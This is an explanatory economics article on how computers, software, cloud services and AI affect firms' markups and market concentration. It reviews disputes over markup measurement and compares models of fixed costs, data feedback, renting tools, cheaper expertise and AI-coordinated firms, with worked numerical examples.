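# Market power and digital technology adoption: whether AI and digital tools raise or lower concentration

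## Market power, markups and concentration, and how they are measured

Industrial organisation is the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and set prices, including how digital technology affects competition. Over the past half-century firms have adopted computers, software and robots, then computing power rented over the internet, and most recently artificial intelligence (AI). Economists disagree about which firms gain most. If the largest firms do, sales become more concentrated and customers may pay more, whereas the leaders lose market share if small and new firms gain most.

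Digital tools, including AI, could plausibly raise or lower concentration. A digital system often has a large fixed cost, one that does not grow with output. A $10 million stock-control system costs a retailer with $10 billion of sales a tenth of a cent per dollar sold, but costs a retailer with $100 million of sales ten cents. Large firms also produce more data, which AI systems need. But renting software by the month removes most of the fixed cost, so a small firm can use the same tool as a large one. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, add that small businesses expect an easier move to AI than their larger competitors, which have more rigid organisations.

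These technologies differ enough that they are unlikely to all affect concentration in the same way. Computers and software a firm owns need a large outlay before they earn anything, as do industrial robots, which mostly take over work on the production line. Cloud services let a firm rent computing power and software and pay for them as it uses them. Non-generative AI predicts, classifies or recommends, for example by forecasting demand for each product in a shop. It was the main kind of AI in business use before late 2022, and building it usually took specialists and a firm's own data. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, and most firms use it by subscribing to another company's model.

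Studies also differ on what counts as using a technology. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets can lead to different conclusions because some capture the invention of AI and others its use, and some capture in-house work and others outsourcing. Firooz and colleagues, for instance, count a firm as an adopter if it advertises for AI skills, so an accountant's office that pays for a chatbot but hires nobody would not count.

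### Market power and the markup

Market power is a firm's ability to hold its price above its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, without losing most of its customers. Economists usually measure it with the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost. If a firm sells a product for $12 and one more unit costs $10 to supply, its markup is 1.2.

A markup above 1 does not by itself mean that the firm makes excess profit, since it also has fixed costs to cover. Suppose the firm above has fixed costs of $2 for each unit it sells. Its average cost is then $12, the same as its price, and it breaks even. The general relation is

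profit as a share of sales = 1 − average cost ÷ (markup × marginal cost),

which in this case gives 1 − 12 ÷ (1.2 × 10) = 0. This matters a great deal for digital technology, because software tends to raise fixed costs and lower marginal ones. A firm can computerise, end up with a higher markup, and earn nothing extra.

### Concentration

Concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for an industry's sales. Two common measures are the market share of the largest firm or few firms, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. The HHI ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

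In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the shares become 50, 25, 15 and 10%, the HHI rises to 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450. The combined share of the top three firms is 90% in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would report no change. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is about 3.3 before and 2.9 after. US competition agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

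The HHI does measure market power in one textbook case, the Cournot model, where firms sell an identical product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Each firm's margin, (price − marginal cost) ÷ price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in quantity sold when price rises by 1%. The average margin, weighted by sales, equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the same elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the two markets above would have average margins of 15% and 17.25%.

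Outside that model the link is loose. For about 25 years after 1951, economists correlated industry concentration with accounting profits to try to detect weak competition. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the programme's failure partly to Harold Demsetz's 1973 objection that productive firms grow large and earn more, so concentration and profit can rise together without collusion.

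Concentration and markups can both rise while prices fall. For example, a retailer might install software that cuts its marginal cost per item from $8 to $6, then lower its price from $10 to $9 and win customers from its rivals. Concentration rises, and so does the retailer's markup, from 1.25 to 1.5, because it passed on only part of the saving. Yet its customers pay less than before. Conversely, if all firms in a market raise their prices together, customers pay more, but market shares may not change.

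The boundary of the market matters as much. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, who found that between 1990 and 2014 concentration in US product markets rose at the national level and fell at the local level. For example, if ten towns of equal size each have one shop, every local market is a monopoly with an HHI of 10,000, but the national HHI is only 1,000 because each shop has a tenth of national sales. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the sales, each local HHI falls to 5,000, while the national HHI rises to 2,750 because the chain has 50% of national sales and each old shop has 5%. Shoppers in every town have more choice, although the national HHI alone would suggest the reverse.

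Whether to use local or national concentration depends on where customers can buy. Local concentration is the right measure for groceries or haircuts, but national concentration is more accurate for products that people buy online from anywhere.

Data coverage is also a problem. Many studies of AI and concentration, including one by Firooz and colleagues, compute shares from Compustat, a database of the accounts of firms listed on US stock markets. Fernald and colleagues point out that listed firms account for only about half of industry sales, that about 40% of the sales in the database come from foreign operations, and that concentration measures computed from it correlate only weakly with those from the economic census.

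### How the average markup moves

Economists usually report markups as a sales-weighted average across firms, which can rise even when no firm changes its markup. For example, if one firm has a markup of 1.1, another has a markup of 1.5, and their sales are equal, the average is 1.30. If sales shift so that the first firm has 40% and the second has 60%, the average rises to 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.34. Some authors weight by costs instead, because a high markup inflates a firm's sales. With a single variable input and no fixed costs, cost weights give lower averages in this example, 1.27 before the shift and 1.31 after it.

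If firms that adopt digital tools already had high markups and the tools helped them grow, the average markup would rise even though each of them priced as before.

The best-known estimates come from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020). It estimates that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the rise in the average came from sales shifting towards high-markup firms. The rest came from changes in firms' own markups, with market shares held fixed, and from the entry and exit of firms.

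### The production approach

Markups are hard to estimate because researchers seldom observe marginal cost. One method models demand in a single industry to estimate how sensitive buyers are to price, then assumes a form of competition to infer marginal cost. This requires prices and quantities for every product, so it is impractical for a whole economy. De Loecker and colleagues instead use the production approach, which starts from a firm's costs and requires no model of its customers or rivals.

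The idea is that a firm which minimises cost reveals its marginal cost through any input it can adjust freely. Suppose that 1% more of such an input yields 0.85% more output. Economists call this number, 0.85, the output elasticity of the input. Suppose also that spending on the input takes 70% of the firm's revenue. Buying 1% more of it costs 0.70% of revenue and, at the current price, yields output worth 0.85% of revenue. Price therefore exceeds marginal cost by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.21. In general,

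markup = output elasticity of the input ÷ the input's share of revenue.

The formula holds if the firm can adjust the input within the period and cannot influence the input's price. The revenue share comes from company accounts. De Loecker and colleagues use cost of goods sold as the input. This accounting line covers expenses directly attributable to production, such as materials, production labour and energy.

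Researchers have to estimate the elasticity. A simple regression of output on inputs would overstate how much the inputs contribute, because a firm that becomes more productive also buys more inputs. The researchers therefore use each firm's investment and capital as a proxy for its unobserved productivity, and last year's cost of goods sold to predict this year's. They estimate the elasticity separately for each broad sector and over moving five-year windows. When they instead fix it at 0.85 for every firm and year, the average markup follows much the same path, so nearly all of the measured rise comes from the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold.

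### The overhead problem

That ratio can change for reasons unrelated to pricing. Company accounts split operating costs between cost of goods sold and overhead, which Compustat lists as "selling, general and administrative" expenses. Overhead includes advertising, managers' pay, office costs and much software spending. For example, a firm might shift costs equal to 5% of its sales from cost of goods sold to software overhead. This example leaves out the cost of capital for simplicity.

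| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | 70 | 65 |
| Overhead | 20 | 25 |
| Profit | 10 | 10 |
| Measured markup (0.85 × sales ÷ cost of goods sold) | 1.21 | 1.31 |

Price, total cost and profit are the same in both columns, and the measured markup has gone up by a tenth.

The meaning of the increase depends on what changed inside the firm. If the firm only reclassified the same staff in its accounts, marginal cost has not changed and the increase is spurious. If software replaced warehouse clerks, marginal cost may have fallen. The markup would then have risen in the strict sense, but the firm would have gained no profit and its customers would pay the same price as before. The change in technology may also have lowered the output elasticity of the remaining inputs. If the elasticity fell from 0.85 to 0.79, the correct markup would still be 1.21, and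 a researcher who held the elasticity fixed would mistake new technology for market power.

This matters for research on AI because Firooz and colleagues measure the markup as the logarithm of sales minus the logarithm of cost of goods sold, with no adjustment for overhead. By that measure, the firm in the table has raised its markup by about 7%. The measure could also be biased downward. A firm that replaces its own servers with rented cloud capacity, and records the rent as cost of goods sold, would appear to have cut its markup.

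In a 2018 paper that Fernald and colleagues review, James Traina added overhead to the cost of goods sold and treated the sum as the flexible input, which removed most of the measured rise in markups. His estimated markup rises from 1.19 in 1950 to 1.45 in 2016 with cost of goods sold alone, but only from 1.15 to 1.17 with overhead included. De Loecker and colleagues reply that a measure of this kind is close to an operating profit rate, because it counts as variable many costs that do not vary with output. They also find a larger increase than Traina's when they compute it themselves, from 1.08 to 1.18.

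De Loecker and colleagues' main defence is that profits rose. Overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total cost, but if markups had risen only to cover it, profits would have stayed flat. By their calculation, the average profit rate rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016. Susanto Basu objected that a markup of 1.61 implies far larger profits than those observed. If average cost equals marginal cost, the formula given earlier yields profits of 38% of sales. De Loecker and colleagues answer that this calculation leaves out fixed costs and treats the economy as a single firm. Correcting for fixed costs alone lowers the implied rate to 20%, and correcting for both lowers it to 5%, near the observed figure.

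The answer to Basu is convincing as arithmetic, but the profit evidence is weaker for software. Much of what firms spend on software, data and organisation creates intangible capital, meaning productive assets without physical form, yet accounts typically record this spending as a current expense. Fernald and colleagues note that this leaves out the yearly cost of using those assets and so overstates profit. De Loecker and colleagues acknowledge a version of the point. If entry were free and firms expected no excess profit, unrecorded start-up costs must have grown from 1% to 8% of sales. They doubt that these costs grew so much, but such growth is possible for firms that spent years building software and data before they had much revenue.

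### Other criticisms and the replies

Fernald and colleagues describe the production-based markup as a residual, the part of the revenue share that the estimated elasticity doesn't explain. Every error in the data or the model therefore ends up in the markup.

In principle, any flexible input should give the same markup estimate. Devesh Raval found that US manufacturing markups between 1970 and 2010 rose by about 90% when he used labour and fell by about half when he used materials. One explanation is labour-saving technology. Automation shrinks labour's share of revenue, and if the model holds labour's output elasticity fixed, the whole drop shows up as a higher markup. Mert Demirer allowed for such technology and found that US manufacturing markups rose from 1.25 to 1.30, rather than from 1.30 to 1.50. Using census records of manufacturing plants, Foster, Haltiwanger and Tuttle found a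 rising markup when they assumed that all plants in a broad sector shared one technology, and a flat one when they let technology differ between narrow industries. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that output elasticities have not risen and that markups grew because of reallocation and falling input shares. This does not fully answer the objection that elasticities may have fallen at the firms that changed most.

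Employers' power over wages also causes errors in markup estimates. The estimates assume that firms take input prices as given, so when a firm can pay workers less than they add to its revenue, its low wage bill looks like a high markup. Mertens and Mottironi (2025), in *Do larger firms exert more market power?*, combined accounts with product prices and found that larger firms have lower markups than smaller ones but hold wages down more.

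A deeper objection is that the formula needs the elasticity of quantity, but accounts record revenue, which is price times quantity. Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch showed in 2021 that a regression on revenue recovers the true elasticity divided by the markup. For the firm with an elasticity of 0.85 and a markup of 1.21, that is 0.70, which is also the input's share of revenue. Dividing one by the other therefore gives an estimated markup of exactly 1, whatever the true markup. De Loecker and colleagues propose adding market shares to the regression as a proxy for the missing prices. De Ridder, Grassi and Morzenti found a correlation of only 0.3 between markups estimated with and without prices in French manufacturing data. Most research on digital adoption relies on changes in measured markups, which can still be informative if the distortion is stable over time, even when their level is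 uninformative.

The sharpest dispute is about the sample. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* that has the same title, found that the original code dropped firms with missing data on capital or overhead. This removed 27% of the observations, and the published article did not mention it. US rules do not require firms to report overhead separately, and firms such as Ford, UPS and Delta Airlines have not always done so. When Benkard and colleagues put these firms back, they found that the markup rises slowly until 2008 and then jumps, almost entirely because of finance and insurance. Much of the jump is due to accounting, since the database counts banks' interest income as sales but usually leaves their interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. Without finance, the average markup rises from just under 1.30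 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied in 2025 that the new results come from outliers in a single industry, pharmaceuticals, where some small firms have costs but hardly any sales. Benkard and colleagues then removed the industry and got nearly the same line as before. The evidence so far favors Benkard and colleagues.

| US estimate | Years | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
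| De Loecker and colleagues, listed firms | 1980–2016 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| Benkard and colleagues, fuller sample without finance | mid-1980s–2016 | just under 1.30 | about 1.35 |
| Traina, cost of goods sold only | 1950–2016 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| Traina, overhead included | 1950–2016 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Demirer, standard technology | 1961–2018 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Demirer, labour-saving technology allowed | 1961–2018 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
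| Foster and colleagues, flexible technology, broad sectors | 1977–2012 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Foster and colleagues, flexible technology, narrow industries | 1977–2012 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the fuller sample, sales still move towards high-markup firms, and the gap between the top and middle of the markup distribution still widens, though by about half as much. But the markups of existing firms fall on average. Benkard and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms have moved towards more capital-intensive technologies or into less competitive markets, not that competition has generally weakened. Baker and Scott Morton reject the wider scepticism, arguing that studies with very different methods, and so different weaknesses, all point to growing market power in the United States.

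## Models of why adoption favours large firms or small ones

Even in Benkard and colleagues' fuller sample, sales moved towards firms with high markups. Software and AI could cause such a shift in several ways, though they could also help small firms catch up. Models of the effect differ mainly in their assumptions about who pays for the technology and how well each firm uses it.

### Fixed costs

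Suppose a system costs $1 million a year, whatever the size of the firm, and cuts the cost of each unit by 5%. A firm gains from it only if its annual costs are above $20 million, the level at which a 5% saving covers the cost of the system. A firm with costs of $10 million would save $500,000 and end up $500,000 worse off. A firm with costs of $200 million would save $10 million and gain $9 million after paying for the system, or 4.5% of its costs. Even if the two firms were equally efficient before the system existed, the larger one can now cut its price, win customers and spread the fixed cost over even more sales.

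If this mechanism matters, large firms should adopt first, and smaller firms should follow as the system gets cheaper. If the system cost $200,000 a year, the threshold would be $4 million. A falling price can therefore widen the gap between large and small firms at first and narrow it later. Concentration rises and then falls in a similar way in Firooz and colleagues' model.

*Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder, 2023) adds innovation to this mechanism. In the model, each product has one seller, the firm that offers the most quality for the money. Other firms and start-ups do research to invent a better version and take over the product, and these improvements are the source of long-run growth. A seller can also spend on software to cut its marginal cost, but larger cuts get expensive quickly. With De Ridder's parameters, halving marginal cost takes about 13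 times as much software spending as cutting it by a tenth. Some firms must spend more than others to get the same saving.

An incumbent's skill with software can protect it from a better product. Suppose the incumbent can break even at a price of $80, while a start-up with a version 10% better needs $100. The start-up's price per unit of quality is $100 ÷ 1.10, or about $91, so the incumbent can undercut it and keep the market. The start-up would need a version more than 25% better, and the average improvement in the US version of the model is 6%. Firms that expect to lose in this way do less research, and fewer start-ups enter. Nobody builds on the inventions that fail. The incumbent's software does not make up for this, because later innovators cannot build on a rival's internal systems as they can on a better product.

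Customers do not get lower prices when the incumbent computerises, either. The incumbent charges the most it can without losing sales to the next-best firm, which has no software because it does not expect to sell anything. If the incumbent's product is 6% better than the rival's and software cuts its marginal cost by 10%, its markup rises from 1.06 to 1.06 ÷ 0.90, or 1.18. The incumbent keeps the whole saving, whereas the retailer in the earlier example lowered its price from $10 to $9.

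De Ridder fits the model to US listed firms, whose fixed costs rose from about 13% to 23% of total costs between 1979 and 2015. In the simulation, 7.9% of new firms get software at a cost 26% lower than everyone else's. As these firms spread, productivity growth rises from 1.3% a year to a peak of 1.6% after eight years, then slows. In the long run, growth is 0.3 percentage points lower than at the start and the entry rate is 4.6 points lower. The average markup is 14.6 points higher because sales move to firms that already had high markups. The changes are smaller with French data, and markups rise by 5.6 points.

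De Ridder chose the model's parameters to match the fall in entry, so that fall is not independent support for the model. The rise in markups is a fairer test, and the model produces about half of the 27-point rise that De Ridder measures among US listed firms. But that measurement is open to the same doubts as other markup estimates for listed firms, so the true rise may be smaller. The direct evidence is also mixed. In both countries, firms that spend more on software relative to sales have higher markups, but the link is at least 90% weaker when comparing the same firm across years. De Ridder expects some of this weakening, because skill with software is a lasting trait of a firm in the model. The weakening also means that something else about these firms, such as good management, could explain both the software spending and the markups.

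The outcome depends heavily on how many firms get the better software. If 25% of new firms get it instead of 7.9%, welfare in the simulation rises by the equivalent of 2% of consumption, compared with a fall of 8.9% in the main case. If 50% get it, the gain is about 20%. So fixed costs need not slow entry, and the harm in this model comes from a few firms having much better software than the rest.

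*A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a firm's overhead grows with the square of its number of product lines, so doubling the lines quadruples the overhead. This rising cost stops the most efficient firms from taking over every market. When overhead falls, as it might with better information systems, those firms expand into more lines and become superstar firms, meaning highly productive firms with a large and growing share of their industry's sales.

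In the version fitted to US data, the efficient firms are the top 0.37% of firms and produce about 18% more per worker than the others, and each innovation makes a product about 25% better. The markup depends on who the leader is and who comes second:

| Leader | Next-best firm | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Ordinary | 1.47 |
| Efficient | Efficient | 1.25 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1.25 |
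| Ordinary | Efficient | 1.05 |

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, overhead costs must fall by 19% to match the actual rise in the top firms' share of sales from 45.9% to 58%. Each firm then faces an efficient rival more often, so markups fall from 1.36 to 1.33 at the efficient firms and from 1.15 to 1.13 at the others. The average markup stays at 1.24 because sales move to the efficient firms, whose markups are higher. Productivity growth is higher for about five years, but lower markups reduce the reward for innovation, and growth settles about 0.25 percentage points below its initial rate.

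Markups within firms stay constant in De Ridder's model but fall in Aghion and colleagues' model. Benkard and colleagues found that existing firms' markups fell on average, which fits the second model better. That model holds the number of firms fixed, however, so it has no prediction about entry.

### Data

A firm with more customers collects more data, which it may use to serve customers better and win more of them. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) model this process, which they call the data feedback loop, in *A Model of the Data Economy*. In each period, a firm has to guess the best way to operate, such as how much to stock or where to send its vans, and the best way keeps changing. Each sale provides a noisy clue. A firm with more clues guesses better, makes a better product and earns more per unit, so it produces more and gets more clues.

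A single new firm in this model can grow along an S-shaped path, slowly while it has little data, then quickly as the loop strengthens, and then slowly again as it levels off. Many small firms stay small, and few firms stay medium-sized for long. An entrant with no data may have to sell at a loss at first to gather some. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made large profits.

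Entry depends partly on who can pay for early losses. In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics*, Veldkamp, Farboodi and colleagues find that small firms that are good with data can overtake traditional incumbents if they can finance these losses. Large firms may also have an advantage in raising money. Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp argued in 2018 that investors have more data to analyse about large firms, which makes lending to them or buying their shares less risky and so lowers their cost of capital.

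The main limit on the data feedback loop is that each extra piece of data is worth less than the one before. Suppose a shop forecasts its daily demand, and its forecast error has a variance of 1.5 when it has no data. Of this, 0.5 comes from chance that no data could predict, and the other 1.0 falls to 1 ÷ (1 + n) after n equally informative observations. The total variance is 0.6 with 9 observations and 0.51 with 99, so a rival with about a tenth of the leader's data is nearly as accurate. For some parameter values in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, the loop is never strong enough to outweigh these diminishing returns.

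Data also goes out of date, and a large stock loses a larger share of its value than a small one. If a firm's precision (one divided by the variance of its forecast) is P, and conditions drift by a variance of 0.1 each period, the old data gives a precision of 1 ÷ (1/P + 0.1) in the next period. A firm with a precision of 1 drops to 0.91, a loss of 9%. A firm with a precision of 10 drops to 5, a loss of half, so the leader has to collect a great deal of new data to maintain its precision.

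A small firm could also buy data. Many firms can use the same data at once, so a seller keeps some of what it sells, and in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model buying data helps a new firm grow faster. The model assumes that no firm is big enough to affect the market price, so a seller has no particular competitor to worry about, though in practice it often does. Jones and Tonetti argued in 2020 that firms may hoard data for fear that a rival will use it to replace them, and that data would spread more widely if consumers owned it.

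Konishi (2026), in *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, adds the feedback loop to a standard model of firms entering and leaving an industry. As firms get better at using data, the top firms' share, the HHI and the entry rate all rise at first, then fall once diminishing returns erode the leaders' advantage. Concentration initially rises with entry because a high entry rate means many small young firms, which raises the top firms' relative share. In De Ridder's model, by contrast, entry falls in the long run as concentration rises, so data on entry can help identify which mechanism is at work in an industry.

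Data can also change measured markups without any firm raising its prices. A firm that forecasts well can produce more of the goods its customers want most, and if those goods have higher markups, its average markup rises. In *Data and Markups*, Eeckhout and Veldkamp propose a way to remove the effects of data from markups to get a better measure of market power.

### Renting

A provider can pay a tool's fixed cost once and sell access to every firm. If a subscription costs $2,000 a year and cuts a firm's costs by 3%, it pays for itself once the firm's annual costs exceed about $67,000 (2,000 ÷ 0.03), as a small café's would. If the provider charges per user, a firm pays more as it grows, so size gives it little or no advantage.

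*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI tools into the software its sellers already use. After a free month, each seller pays about $14 a month, so a 3% saving would cover the fee for any shop with annual costs above about $5,600. The tools also draw on data from the whole platform, so a new shop can benefit from other sellers' sales data. Renting AI tools can therefore weaken large firms' advantages in both data and fixed costs.

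Low prices alone do not shift market share, because large firms can subscribe too. Suppose a large firm has already built a system that saves it 5% of its costs, and a small firm with costs of $500,000 has no such system. A $2,000 subscription to a tool that cuts costs by 3% gives the small firm a net saving of 2.6%. If the tool only duplicates what the large firm has, the gap between them falls from 5 points to 2.4. If the large firm can add the full 3% to its existing saving, the gap grows to 5.4 points. Renting should reduce concentration most in industries where the leaders had already built their own version of the tool, and it may have little or no effect where the tool is new to everyone.

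The subscription price is only part of the cost. Someone also has to choose the tool, connect it to the firm's records and teach staff to use it. If that takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, the first-year cost doubles to $4,000 and the break-even point to about $133,000. The OECD background paper *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) warns of an "AI divide" because larger firms can more easily absorb the upfront cost and fit AI into their work.

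Renting software does not remove the obstacle to entry in De Ridder's model, where firms already pay for software every year, as they would with a subscription. Entry falls because some firms get much more out of the same spending, so a cheaper tool helps only if the others learn to use it about as well.

### Cheaper expertise

Small firms often cannot employ specialists, because a specialist costs the same whether the firm has a little work for them or a lot. A bookkeeper, a designer and a data analyst might together cost $200,000 a year. That is 2% of sales for a firm that sells $10 million a year and 40% for one that sells $500,000. If AI did half of their work, the larger firm would save 1% of its sales and the smaller one 20%. Few firms with sales of $500,000 employ all three, so in practice a small firm would gain by doing work it used to skip or do badly.

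If AI can do work that used to need specialist staff, it lowers what the OECD calls the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm reaches its lowest cost per unit. A firm could then enter a market with fewer people, and entry should rise most in fields that relied on specialists, such as design or professional services. The effect on markups is less clear. AI helps customers compare offers, which pushes prices down, but it also helps small firms tailor their products, and a firm whose product differs from its rivals' can charge more.

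How well a firm uses AI also depends on its managers. De Ridder cites a 2012 study by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, which found that American-owned establishments in Europe got larger productivity gains from information technology than others did. The gains rose when an American firm bought an establishment, which suggests that the owner's management mattered more than the site or its equipment. Schivardi and Schmitz found in 2019 that poor management explained why Italian firms adopted little information technology and gained little from it.

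Generative AI could be different because it can supply advice as well as computing power, but the firm still has to judge the advice. Barwick and colleagues cite a trial by Otis and colleagues in which an AI business assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly. The two groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

In Barwick and colleagues' model, either small or large firms can gain more from AI, because AI fills a larger gap at a firm with few capabilities, but a capable firm may use more of what AI offers. Suppose a small firm does 40% of its tasks well, a large one does 80%, and AI could in principle fix the rest. If the large firm uses everything AI offers, it improves on 20% of its tasks. The small firm gains more than that if it uses half of what AI offers, improving on 30% of its tasks, but less if it uses only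 a quarter, improving on 15%.

### Organisation

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why one giant firm does not employ everyone. A large part of the usual answer is that coordinating people gets harder as their number rises. Messages get lost, meetings multiply and teams begin to pursue their own goals. AI that coordinates work better than people do could let firms grow larger.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate two abilities of a worker, who may be a person or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). Competence is how well the worker does the task itself. Coordination is how well the worker works with others. In their worked example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

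competence × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where c is the average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the drag from coordination, which gets worse with size as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest at

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1.

Competence does not appear in the second formula. If every worker becomes twice as good at the task, output per worker doubles at every firm size, so the best size stays the same. The best size rises steeply with the coordination score. It is 6 workers at 0.75, the score Imas and colleagues give their human specialists, 16.5 at 0.90, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and a single giant firm supplies any market with enough demand. Firms made up of people can survive in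 smaller markets.

Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts. They argue that current AI is still poor at coordination, citing tests in which multi-agent systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks. If they are right, better AI is more likely to produce leaner firms than giant ones in the near term, because a manager can get more done with fewer people. AI agents could also shrink firms by making outsourcing easier relative to doing the work in-house. Shahidi and colleagues suggested in 2025 that agents might remove much of the cost of finding suppliers and agreeing contracts.

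Imas and colleagues assume that every active firm just breaks even, so the giant firm in their model earns no excess profit. With a coordination score of 1.04, a very large firm that adds 1% more AI agents gets about 1.04% more output. Its average cost is therefore about 4% above its marginal cost, and it needs a markup of about 1.04 to break even. But a giant firm would keep its price that low only if a competitor could enter at a similar size straight away, since a small entrant would have much higher costs. Without that threat, the firm could charge much more.

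The predictions for each mechanism are below. The markup entries for renting and expertise assume that new competitors push prices down.

| Mechanism | Entry | Share of the largest firms | Markups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of software that a few firms use much better | Rises briefly, then falls | Rises | Average rises as sales move to high-markup firms |
| Cheaper overhead for firms with many product lines | No prediction, since the number of firms is fixed | Rises | Fall within firms, average about the same |
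| Data feedback loop | Rises, then falls as firms get better at using data | Rises, then falls | Measured average can rise through a change in the mix of products |
| Renting | Rises | Falls if the tool duplicates what leaders already have, otherwise may not change | Fall at existing firms |
| Cheaper expertise | Rises, most in fields that needed specialists | Falls, unless larger firms are much better at using AI | Fall where customers compare more easily, may rise where products become more distinct |
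| AI that coordinates work, score below 1 | Little change | Rises somewhat as the best size grows | Little change |
| AI that coordinates work, score above 1 | Falls in large markets | One firm supplies a large market | Just above 1 if rivals can enter at full size, otherwise much higher |

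## A calibrated model in which concentration first rises and then falls

Firooz and colleagues combine two of these mechanisms in one model, where a fixed cost favours large firms but any firm can buy AI from outside suppliers. They calibrate the model to the US economy by choosing parameters that reproduce certain facts, such as the share of firms that use AI. As AI spreads in the model, concentration rises until roughly 15% of firms use it and then falls. About 18% of US firms used AI in the survey they rely on, so they forecast that concentration will fall as AI spreads further.

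### Firm size and the markup

The model has a fixed set of firms that make goods, each the only seller of its own product. A firm that raises its price loses customers to other products, but a larger firm loses proportionally fewer of them and so charges a higher markup:

elasticity of demand = 7.21 × q^(−1.73 ÷ 7.21)

markup = elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

Here q is the firm's output, on a scale where 1 is the size every firm would have if all were equal.

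| q | Elasticity | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.21 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 6.11 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 1.26 |

The rule also determines how a cost saving is split between a firm and its customers. Suppose a firm with q = 1 cuts its marginal cost by 5% and other firms' prices stay the same. It lowers its price by about 3.9%, sells about 32% more, and raises its markup from 1.161 to 1.174. Customers get nearly four-fifths of the saving, whereas in De Ridder's model the incumbent keeps all of it.

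The numbers 7.21 and 1.73 come from *How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2023), which fits a model with this kind of demand to US manufacturing. A January 2019 draft used 10.18 instead of 7.21, and an exponent of −0.14 instead of −0.24. Those values give markups of 1.11 at q = 1 and 1.14 at q = 5, so markups rise with size only a third as much as they do with the 2023 values.

### Which firms adopt

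A firm without AI produces with ordinary workers only. If it pays a fixed cost, which represents retraining staff, reorganising work and securing data, it can replace some of those workers with a combination of AI and workers who have AI skills. The fixed cost is proportional to the firm's productivity, but output rises much faster than productivity across firms. Before any firm adopts AI, the firm at the 90th percentile is 14% more productive than the median firm and produces about twice as much, so it would pay 14% more for AI but spread the cost over about twice the output. As a result, every firm above a productivity cutoff adopts AI.

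Many small suppliers make the AI from energy and data. Each sells its own version at a markup of 1.5, and new suppliers enter until they just recover their entry cost. All firms that make goods generate data as they produce, whether or not they use AI, and sell it to the AI suppliers in a competitive market.

### Why concentration peaks

Firooz and colleagues consider two reasons why AI might spread. Its price may fall because suppliers get better at making it, or the fixed cost of adopting it may fall.

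When the price of AI falls, existing users use more of it (the usage margin) and more firms start using it (the adoption margin). If AI gets 10% cheaper and wages do not change, a firm that already uses it buys about 21% more AI per ordinary worker. Its costs fall and it takes sales from other firms. Since the existing users are large, this raises concentration. The lower price also leads smaller firms to adopt AI, and they win back some of those sales.

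This example shows how the two margins have opposing effects on concentration. Suppose there are 100 firms, and adopting AI raises a firm's sales by 25%, or by 50% once AI gets cheaper. The table shows sales in millions of dollars.

| | 10 large firms | 20 medium firms | 70 small firms | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Large firms adopt | 50 | 30 | 30 | 45% |
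| Medium firms adopt too | 50 | 37.5 | 30 | 43% |
| Medium firms adopt and large firms' gain doubles | 60 | 37.5 | 30 | 47% |
| All firms adopt and gain 50% | 60 | 45 | 45 | 40% |

In the calibrated model, the usage margin is stronger below about 15% adoption, and the adoption margin is stronger above it.

When only the fixed cost falls, existing users have already paid it and their running costs barely change, so nearly all the effect on concentration comes from additional firms adopting AI. Early adopters are among the top 10% of firms by size, and their growth raises that group's share. Later adopters come from outside the group and lower its share. This reasoning alone implies a peak at about 10% adoption, but in the simulation the share peaks at roughly 15%, as it does when AI gets cheaper.

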